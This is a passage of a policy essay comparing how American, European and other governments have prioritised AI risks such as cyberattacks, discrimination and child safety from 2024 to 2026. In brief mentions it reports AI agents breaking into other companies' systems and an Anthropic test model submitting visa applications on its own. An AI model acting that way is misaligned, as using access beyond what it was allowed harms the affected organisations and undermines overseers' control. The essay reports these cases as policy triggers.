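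The language changed next. Jacobson and colleagues quote Vice President Vance telling the Paris summit that February, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He assigned it to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden flaws in foreign models. He also wanted it to resist burdensome regulation by other countries.

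In the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Bias stayed on the agenda, but the concern shifted from discrimination, such as software that rejects black applicants, to chatbots with left-wing opinions. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the plan called for advanced models bought by the government to reflect "objective truth" and to be free of "top-down ideological bias".

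The deletions affect only a small part of the framework, which covers diversity and the environment in a few lines. Most of the material on false information is in the 2024 companion. A company that already checks its hiring software for bias could keep doing so. The instruction probably has more influence inside NIST, where staff can read it as a warning not to propose new work on those subjects.

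| Topic | Under Biden | Under Trump, to mid-2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests by the institute | In the institute's new mandate | Survived |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests; screening of DNA orders | In the new mandate; tougher screening planned | Survived |
| Reports on the largest models | Compulsory | Voluntary agreements | Duty dropped |
| Control of advanced models | Tests of AI development skills | Support for research on control | Survived |
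| Foreign models | Little public work | Tests of Chinese models for security flaws and propaganda | Grew |
| Discrimination | In the framework and the order | White House told NIST to delete references to diversity | Dropped |
| Misinformation | Labels for AI-generated content | White House told NIST to delete references | Dropped |
| Climate and environment | In the framework and its companion | White House told NIST to delete references to climate change | Dropped |
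| Jobs | Studies and advice for employers | Training and research on job losses | Survived, narrower |
| Children and intimate images | A small part of the order | A new law and an FTC inquiry | Grew |

Whether a risk is a present harm or a frontier risk doesn't predict these outcomes well. Child safety, which concerns a present harm, became a higher priority, while the compulsory reports on frontier models ended. The three subjects the White House told NIST to delete had divided the parties long before anyone connected them with AI.

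These deletions are also poor evidence of crowding out. Removing a paragraph on diversity doesn't add staff who can test models for chemical weapons knowledge. The administration dropped these subjects because it objected to them, and would presumably have dropped them even if no other risk had needed the staff.

### More testing, less publishing

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still running, though the centre had renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the Action Plan. The administration had taken "safety" out of the institute's name,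 but it raised the number of developers with testing agreements from two to five.

The centre's earlier plans also suggest continuity. In January 2025, Biden's last month in office, it issued draft guidance on preventing misuse of advanced models, with appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The draft is the closest thing to a record of what the staff would have done if the president had not changed, and it resembles their later work.

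The centre's work then became harder for outsiders to see. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*). It was still tiny and had no permanent leader (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

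Some secrecy may be justified, because attackers could learn which model to use from a report that a particular one is good at finding unknown software flaws. But without publications, nobody outside the centre can check whether it still tests for biological risk as much as it did in 2024, or whether cyber tests now occupy most of its small staff. If the centre is silent on a subject, outsiders can no longer conclude that it has stopped working on it. The informal reporting line makes the problem worse, because a White House office can redirect a team in conversation without issuing a new written mandate.

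### The Federal Trade Commission before and after

The clearest loss at the FTC was in work on biased software. In December 2023, under its Democratic chair Lina Khan, the agency banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly black and Asian areas. None of the agency's AI cases in 2025 was comparable.

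The FTC pursued false advertising under both parties. In September 2024 it announced five cases against companies that it accused of using AI to deceive people, including DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer". In April 2025, under the Republican Andrew Ferguson, it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was only 53% accurate in tests of general text.

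A 2024 case nearly isolates the effect of the election. Rytr sold a writing service that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words, and some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands. The three Democratic commissioners voted to ban Rytr from selling a review generator. Ferguson and the other Republican dissented because the agency had not shown that anyone had posted a false review and honest customers could also use the tool. The White House later told the FTC, in the Action Plan, to review old investigations and final orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency reopened the Rytr order in December 2025 and set it aside.

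The facts about Rytr and the law were the same in both years. The only differences were the agency's new majority and a White House instruction that matched what the majority's members already thought. But Rytr had few customers, and a single reversal is little evidence of how the agency divided its time.

Child safety remained a priority after the change of administration. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The vote was unanimous, but it doesn't show bipartisan agreement because Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March. Better evidence of agreement is that the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and that 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies about harm to children in August 2025. That December, Trump signed an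 order against state AI laws but said the national law he wanted should leave state protections for children in place.

In the same order, Trump added another item to the FTC's agenda by telling the agency to explain when a state law that makes companies alter truthful AI outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The agency acted on that instruction in July 2026 with a proposed statement that warned companies about complying with such laws.

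The FTC meets the conditions for crowding out more easily than NIST does, because its lawyers can move between kinds of cases and there were fewer of them than before. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had started the financial year with 1,315 staff and would shrink to about 1,100. But he had shown little interest in cases like Rite Aid, so they would probably have become rarer even if children's use of chatbots had not become a concern.

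### How an AI risk becomes a party issue

Child safety and discrimination are both present harms with sympathetic victims, but only child safety remained a priority under both administrations. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson and colleagues, helps explain why. They invited 7,355 state legislators to complete a survey in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states took part. They also traced how three states passed laws on AI between 2019 and 2022.

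Democratic and Republican legislators had similar views on AI in general. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% of all legislators thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties disagreed more about particular uses and remedies. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. Support for formal regulation was 67% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans.

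The survey is stronger evidence of the disagreements than of the agreement. It included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If they all answered the question on ethical risks, the six-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 22 points in the same direction to 10 points in the opposite direction. The 33-point gap on police use is too large to be explained by sampling error. But only about 2% of the legislators replied, and they may have cared more about AI than the rest.

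In the laws themselves, votes depended heavily on how supporters described the problem.

| Law | Main argument | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that predicts a defendant's risk before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Notice and consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021, reports on the race of applicants | Racial bias in hiring | Some Republicans against |
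| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, with bias as one of them | Some Republicans in favour |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first warned that the software could let racial bias into decisions about bail. Opponents denied the bias or said that the existing bail system was worse. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and legislators removed a requirement that the software be free of bias. The amended bill, which opened the software to public inspection, passed with no votes against. The head of a trade association for bail insurers had helped draft it. His members lose business when judges release defendants without bail, which the software was likely to encourage. An established industry therefore wanted regulation to protect itself from AI.

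The first version of Idaho's bill survives, so we can see that a requirement on bias was dropped in favor of transparency. This would be an unusually well-documented case of crowding out, but the bias requirement might have failed anyway. If the alternative was no law at all, the focus on transparency did not crowd it out.

Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping", in which supporters attach a new subject to whichever established policy area will let it pass most easily. Colorado's supporters of limits on facial recognition, for instance, combined schools with policing, which avoided a party fight about crime. On this reasoning, work on AI-aided weapons was fairly safe in 2025 because it could be attached to national security. Work on discrimination was less safe because it was attached to race, on which the parties already had fixed positions. Work on child safety had an advantage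 because few politicians of either party want to vote against protecting children.

The study has limits as a guide to Washington. It covers only bills that became law, so it misses those that party conflict killed and probably makes AI policy look less partisan than it was. The two Colorado laws also differed in more than their framing. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the facial recognition law, which mainly restricted public bodies, while no academic testified on the insurance law, which restricted companies. Either difference could have affected Republican votes. The legislators also gave their answers before ChatGPT's release.

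### The Accord and the change of tone

In the first eight months of 2026 the White House moved towards testing but said little about danger. On 14 September Trump still called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, 2026). Fifteen days later he and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking or gaining access to other systems "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and called it "a form of protection".

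Several pressures had built up at once. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and data centres had become unpopular among people who lived near them.

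The accord responds more to the break-ins than to the poll. It contains little about jobs, children or electricity bills, which are more familiar worries for most voters. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company then promised:

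- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the promises remain voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", and the stated concern is unexpected access to computer systems. A company could meet every deadline without examining whether its model discriminates or makes users dependent.

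Trump changed his language more than his position on regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" if they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026). The testing agreements of May had put frontier risk on the agenda months before it appeared in his speeches that autumn.

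### Who sits on the Force

The people Trump chose for the Force on 4 October have jobs that cover some AI risks much better than others. Clayton, who chairs it, runs the intelligence agencies. His vice-chairs are Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's model testers work, or from the departments of labour, education or health.

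The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the operators of power, water and telephone networks defend themselves, is the most surprising absence. Geller (2026) noted this in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after Trump's announcement. A month later, CISA still had no part in public discussions of the Force, and experts warned that the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). CISA had lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so the White House may have thought it had little to contribute. Even so, the operators' concerns could now lose attention, as hurricanes did when FEMA lost direct access to the White House.

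In November, the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's main link to the Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Fraud and other present harms could come to the Force's attention through this link.

The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Michael began to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan reported that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run the working group on the accord. By late November Clayton was also due to run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a new director (DiMolfetta,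 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). His time for AI oversight is now scarce because he must divide it among three jobs. Two of them concern security, so the subjects furthest from security will probably have to wait.

### The cryptography findings

In early December, newly discovered weaknesses in internet encryption tested how quickly this arrangement could respond. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026). The next day, after the Force's meeting with the six companies, the White House said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reported. On 5 December, Anthropic and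 OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the government first, and they named no algorithms.

The findings reached senior officials' agenda within days, while discrimination by hiring software has not reached it at all in Trump's second term. The findings moved quickly largely because a remedy was ready, a condition Kingdon emphasized. NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, after eight years of work unrelated to AI models, so officials only had to tell people to adopt them sooner. The two companies also moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027.

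It is too early to tell whether the Force's work has changed. Cybersecurity was already one of the three subjects of the risk report it commissioned in October, and the companies had agreed to the accord's commitments before the announcement. The findings may have hastened the deadlines, but wanting to show progress before the new year would have been reason enough for the White House to set some. The findings also make CISA's absence more awkward, because the agency has run a programme since 2022 to help infrastructure operators prepare for this switch. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, and its conclusions will show whether encryption took space from biosecurity or only expanded the part on cybersecurity.

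### Party, events, industry and continuity

Party politics best explains the deletions of 2025 and the Rytr reversal. Even there it can't be the whole explanation, because Britain's Labour government took bias off its institute's agenda in February 2025, months before the Republicans renamed theirs. But the British decision came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and ministers may have been responding to Washington. If so, the two countries aren't independent tests of the explanation. Party politics explains even less about 2026, when the same president who had revoked Biden's reporting duty asked companies to hire safety auditors.

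Events could explain the timing of that later change. But the break-ins by AI agents, the worrying polls and the approaching elections all fell in the same few weeks, and any of them could have led to the accord. The administration set its deadlines a month after the vote, which counts against the idea that it only wanted to calm voters. By then, however, it had another political reason to act, because Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and a working voluntary scheme is an argument against a compulsory one.

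Industry got much of what it wanted, including the end of compulsory reports, the review of FTC orders and an accord without penalties. The president of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to a committee aligned with Trump in 2025, on top of the industry's spending on the midterms. Yet the White House also asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of a new model, which is hard to explain as a favour to the company. In October 2024 dozens of companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had asked Congress to make the institute permanent, so its survival and continued testing might reflect the staff's expertise, the companies' wish for a friendly federal tester, or both.

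Continuity explains why tests for cyber and biological risks survived two name changes, but the centre's expertise didn't protect its right to publish or its independence from the White House. Pierson's theory explains the kind of work a body does better than it explains the conditions the body works under.

These explanations can't be separated further because the presidency has changed only once since the institute was founded, and the models became far more capable in the same two years. A Harris administration might also have expanded cyber testing once AI agents began to break into real companies. The centre's lists of planned tests from before and after January 2025 would help, as would dated drafts of the accord, but the government has published neither. The new Congress will provide a partial test. If attention to risks depends on party, Democratic committee chairs should soon hold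 hearings on discrimination, while the agencies under Trump carry on as before.

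## The European Union and the other national institutes

American and British leaders changed their institutes' priorities with an order or an announcement. In the European Union, the AI Act of June 2024 sets much of the agenda. Amending the Act requires a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and approval from both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. If law can hold priorities in place, as it did at the EPA, the effect should be easy to see in the EU.

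### Two lists from different years

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listing "high-risk" uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Most of these uses involve present harms, such as discrimination.

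Member states began to discuss general-purpose models in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Parliament wrote its rules for such models after the release, in the first half of 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final version that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

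Different bodies handle the two sets of rules. Before selling high-risk hiring software, a company must manage the software's risks, check its data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. National authorities in 27 countries enforce most of these duties. European standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of experts from companies, write the technical standards that show companies how to comply. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, through its AI Office.

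### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact, for instance on public health, security or fundamental rights. It left the list of such risks to a code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

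| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| AI that automates AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
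| Large-scale manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Example to consider |
| Privacy | Suggested | To be considered | Optional | Example to consider |
| Environment | Suggested | To be considered | Absent | Example to consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included large-scale discrimination as one of six compulsory risks. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks later, kept it and explained how the experts chose the risks. They looked for risks that spread quickly, set off other risks or are hard to reverse, and considered whether companies had, or could reasonably develop, a way to assess them. Measurability was therefore an explicit criterion, and discrimination met it because researchers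 had been testing models for bias for years.

In March 2025 the experts drafting the GPAI Code of Practice moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list of risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, quotes their view that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to the group, the experts had also begun to read the Act's definition of systemic risk strictly, counting a risk only if it arose from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. That reading could exclude discrimination, because older and simpler software can also reject job applicants unfairly.

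CDT disputes both arguments. The rules on high-risk uses bind the company that builds a hiring tool, but that company usually can't change the underlying model and may learn little about its training data. The Digital Services Act, another law the experts cited, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. At least one kind of discrimination may therefore grow with capability, and it would then meet even the strict definition.

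The definition was the same in December, when discrimination was still on the compulsory list, so the statute can't by itself explain the change. The experts' backgrounds can't either. Some of them, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were known for their work on frontier risks, but the same people had put discrimination on the first two lists. Between the drafts they received 336 survey responses, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Vance had also attacked European regulation at the Paris summit a month before the third draft. Either could have influenced the experts, or the legal argument may have persuaded them.

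Civil society groups that had taken part in the drafting objected. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that model providers could withhold information from European companies about any optional risk the providers had not selected. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) said the draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Criticism of the list also came from within industry. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, asked in its *EU AI Act* comments for a code that let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead.

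The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, partly restores the rights risks. A company that signs must draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy, abuse images and the concentration of power when it lists the risks its model might pose. It then checks whether each risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact and can spread at scale. If a new model ranks job applicants unfairly, but no more so than models from five years earlier, the company could conclude that the risk isn't systemic and stop there. CSET explains that the company can't drop the four compulsory risks this way.

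The AI Act required a list of risks and set who would have to use it and from what date, but 13 experts decided much of what was on it. Their choice left discrimination with less attention than it would have had under the first draft. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because the experts gave legal reasons and did not say that companies lacked the time to assess a fifth risk.

### Staff for the AI Office

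When the AI Office launched in 2024, the Commission planned about 140 staff in five units covering regulation and compliance, AI safety, research and robotics, AI for social good, and innovation policy. The EU therefore put the promotion and oversight of AI in one body, a combination the United States ended for nuclear power in the 1970s.

The experts who led work on the safety chapter wanted a much larger office. In a statement published with the final code, they supported a call for 200 staff to implement the Act, half of them in the AI safety unit. That unit is the closest to frontier risk, and these experts specialize in its subject.

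Whether 100 staff would be enough depends on how many companies they supervise. The experts assumed that between 5 and 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, but warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A staff of 100 would have ten people for each provider if there were ten providers, but only one for each if there were 100. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged, it would have to either hire many more people or spread its staff across models that no longer pose unusual risks.

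The same statement contains some of the best evidence of crowding out in Brussels, in this case of one kind of work on advanced AI by another. The experts found the AI Office's staff exceptional but few, and constantly occupied with urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the office. Coglianese and Walters' account of mandatory and routine work would predict this. The experts had watched the office for nine months, though they were also arguing for a bigger budget.

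### The postponement of 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those rules were due to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

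| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
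| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Bans on AI for abuse images and for intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 | New |

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 16-month delay covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. The rules on hiring software will therefore take effect 28 months after the rules on models, rather than a year after as originally planned.

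For some products the delay will last much longer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, until its maker significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so this exemption probably matters more for AI built into machines.

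The delay also weakens the reason the experts gave for making discrimination optional in the code. In March 2025 they could expect the rest of the Act to cover much of it from August 2026, but legislators later moved the date. Equality and data protection law still applies, but discrimination remains optional in the code, and the Act's detailed duties for hiring software will start 16 months later than planned.

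Yet the same law added two bans on present harms. They cover AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and systems whose makers fail to take reasonable precautions against such uses. The Commission's November proposal contained neither ban. The Grok scandal followed in January 2026, and by July the bans were law. The timing suggests that the scandal acted as a focusing event and led to the bans, since the images had visible victims and an obvious remedy.

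### Standards, competitiveness or crowding out

Missing standards are the official reason for the delay. According to the amending law, late standards and late national authorities made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* similarly explains that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

The Commission's different treatment of the two sets of rules supports this. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked it to delay both by two years. It refused, then four months later proposed delaying only the rules on high-risk uses. The code for models had been ready three weeks before the rules on models applied, but the standards for high-risk systems were not ready. If pressure from companies had been the whole explanation, the Commission should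 have proposed delaying the rules on models too.

Missing standards explain only part of the amendments. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the governments made those dates fixed, which makes planning easier but also gives companies the full delay even if the standards arrive early. The law also softened a duty to train staff in using AI, extended concessions to somewhat larger companies and moved machinery to separate rules. It asks for standards that combine several laws, with the stated aim of promoting competitiveness and innovation. Missing standards gave legislators a reason to act, but a wish to help European companies probably affected how generous the relief was.

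Crowding out is harder to establish, because the two sets of rules mostly depend on different people. An engineer in the AI Office's safety unit would not otherwise have been setting up a national authority in Portugal. The two sets of rules overlap inside the Commission, which can write its own technical specifications when standards are late. The European Union law lists those specifications and "alternative guidance" as not ready. The Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

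If the officials who should have written the late guidelines spent 2025 on the code for models, then work on models crowded out work on present harms. A staffing plan from 2024 would show how many people the Commission had meant to assign to each. Without one, slow recruitment, legal difficulty or a decision to wait for the postponement could equally explain the delay.

The amendments make such competition more likely. They put the AI Office in charge of many AI products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The same office could then be responsible for overseeing both a popular chatbot's effects on teenagers and its developer's tests for weapons risks. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these products, it has four months to say whether it will. Research on a new frontier risk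 usually has no such deadline. The law also requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff, but leaves the number to be set in later budgets.

The European case suggests that a statute is better at keeping a subject in the law than at keeping work on it on schedule. Discrimination in hiring stayed in the law throughout, but legislators took only eight months to postpone the duties that would have made companies and authorities address it.

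### First priorities in other countries

Most of the other institutes have no such law, so their early work more closely reflects the circumstances in which governments founded them.

| Country | Founding circumstances | Early work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | Followed Japan's leadership of G7 talks on AI and the Bletchley summit | Guides to evaluating and attacking models; criteria include fairness and privacy |
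| Singapore, May 2024 | The government gave a new role to a digital trust centre it had funded since 2022 | Testing methods, safer model design, checking the origin of content |
| South Korea, November 2024 | The president promised an institute at the Seoul summit | Misuse, technical failures and loss of control |
| Canada, November 2024 | C$50 million announced that April to secure the country's advantage in AI | Grants for safety research, including bias against dialects and fake evidence in court |
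| India, January 2025 | Part of a national programme to develop AI | Bias, deepfakes, and tools suited to Indian languages and data |

Araujo and colleagues group Japan with Britain and the United States as the "first wave", because the process that led to Bletchley heavily influenced all three. But Japan's institute made fairness one of ten criteria in its first guide to evaluation, while the early published tests in Britain and the United States did not measure discrimination. Writing a broad guide is easier than building a broad set of tests, so the institutes' actual work may differ less than it appears.

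Singapore's government also took up bias early. In late 2024 its digital regulator invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in language models. It ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, whom the British institute had once announced as a research director.

Araujo and colleagues predicted in 2024 that later institutes might give more weight to innovation and AI's benefits, an emphasis they thought would appeal to developing countries. They cited discussions in India about health, education and farming. India's choice of a network of universities and other partners instead of a single laboratory fits that prediction reasonably well.

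### A grid for choosing responses

No single body in China corresponds to the British institute. Araujo and colleagues described the Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024 as having little government involvement. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 gives some idea of what Chinese researchers and companies prioritize. A university and a safety institute in Beijing led the writing, and contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The report states that it does not represent any country's position, so it can't be read as a government work plan.

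The report sorts situations by how soon someone must act and how bad the consequences could be. A situation is more urgent if harm is already occurring, if it spreads quickly or if there is little time to intervene. Consequences are worse if they reach more people, last longer or are harder to reverse.

| | Limited or easily corrected consequences | Widespread or hard-to-reverse consequences |
|---|---|---|
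| **More urgent** | Contain the harm quickly, warn people and offer remedies | Test before release, restrict or postpone use, keep a way to shut the system down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine checks and periodic review | Monitor for years and adjust how people use AI |

The grid assigns a response to every situation, so present harms and frontier risks don't compete directly. A catastrophe that has never happened can still be urgent if there would be no time to stop it once it began. Voice fraud can be just as urgent for a different reason, but the response to it is warnings and cooperation between platforms instead of tests before release.

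The report's example of job losses shows why the grid is hard to use. It cites a Bank of Korea study in which employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, or 94%, though the study could not isolate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. The grid would probably put this under long-term monitoring. But the report sets no numerical thresholds, so officials could keep monitoring as the losses grew without ever having to treat them as urgent.

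Discrimination by hiring software is also hard to place on the grid. An official who looks at one rejected applicant sees a limited, correctable mistake that needs a routine check, while one who looks at a million applications over ten years sees lasting damage to a whole group. Officials have to state their reasons when they use the grid, but they can't use it to decide which view to take. The grid also omits military AI, which is outside the report's scope.

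The quick responses in the grid depend on people telling each other about harm, which is what governments are least prepared for. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the report assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most were better at creating institutions and writing rules.

### Whether founding circumstances predict later work

Of the six countries compared here, Japan, Singapore, Canada and India took up discrimination in some form in their early work, while Britain and the United States left it out of their published tests. The British and American bodies are also two of the three founded around Bletchley. Both would fall in that group one time in five even if the founding circumstances made no difference, so the pattern is only weak evidence that starting in the Bletchley process led bodies to neglect bias.

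Where the models come from may better explain the institutes' priorities. Most frontier developers are American, and Britain persuaded them to give it early access to their new models. Countries that mostly import models have more reason to check whether those models work in their languages and treat their citizens fairly. This explanation and the previous one both fit Britain and the United States, but only this one fits Japan.

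South Korea offers a better test of the European timetable. Like the European law, its AI Basic Act covers both "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and loans, and the safety of very large models. Both sets of duties took effect on 22 January 2026, though the government promised to delay fines for at least a year. Korea's legislators could learn from the European law and wrote less detailed duties, so they had less reason to wait for technical standards. This shows that a law covering both kinds of risk doesn't have to bring in the rules on models first.

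The EU is the clearest exception to the idea that a founding list predicts later work. The Commission's 2021 list mostly covered present harms, but the rules on models, which were added later, took effect long before the detailed duties for most of the uses on that list. Pierson's theory partly explains this, because writing the code gave the AI Office expertise and contacts that made further work on models easier. It doesn't explain why the older list's two-year head start gave it no similar advantage. The availability of a remedy explains that better, because the code was finished while the standards were still incomplete.

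### The network and the summits

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They began with three subjects: the risks of synthetic content, tests of general-purpose models, and methods for assessing the risks of advanced AI. Funders committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, which includes fraud and sexual images made with AI. The network's first agenda therefore covered a present harm as well as frontier models.

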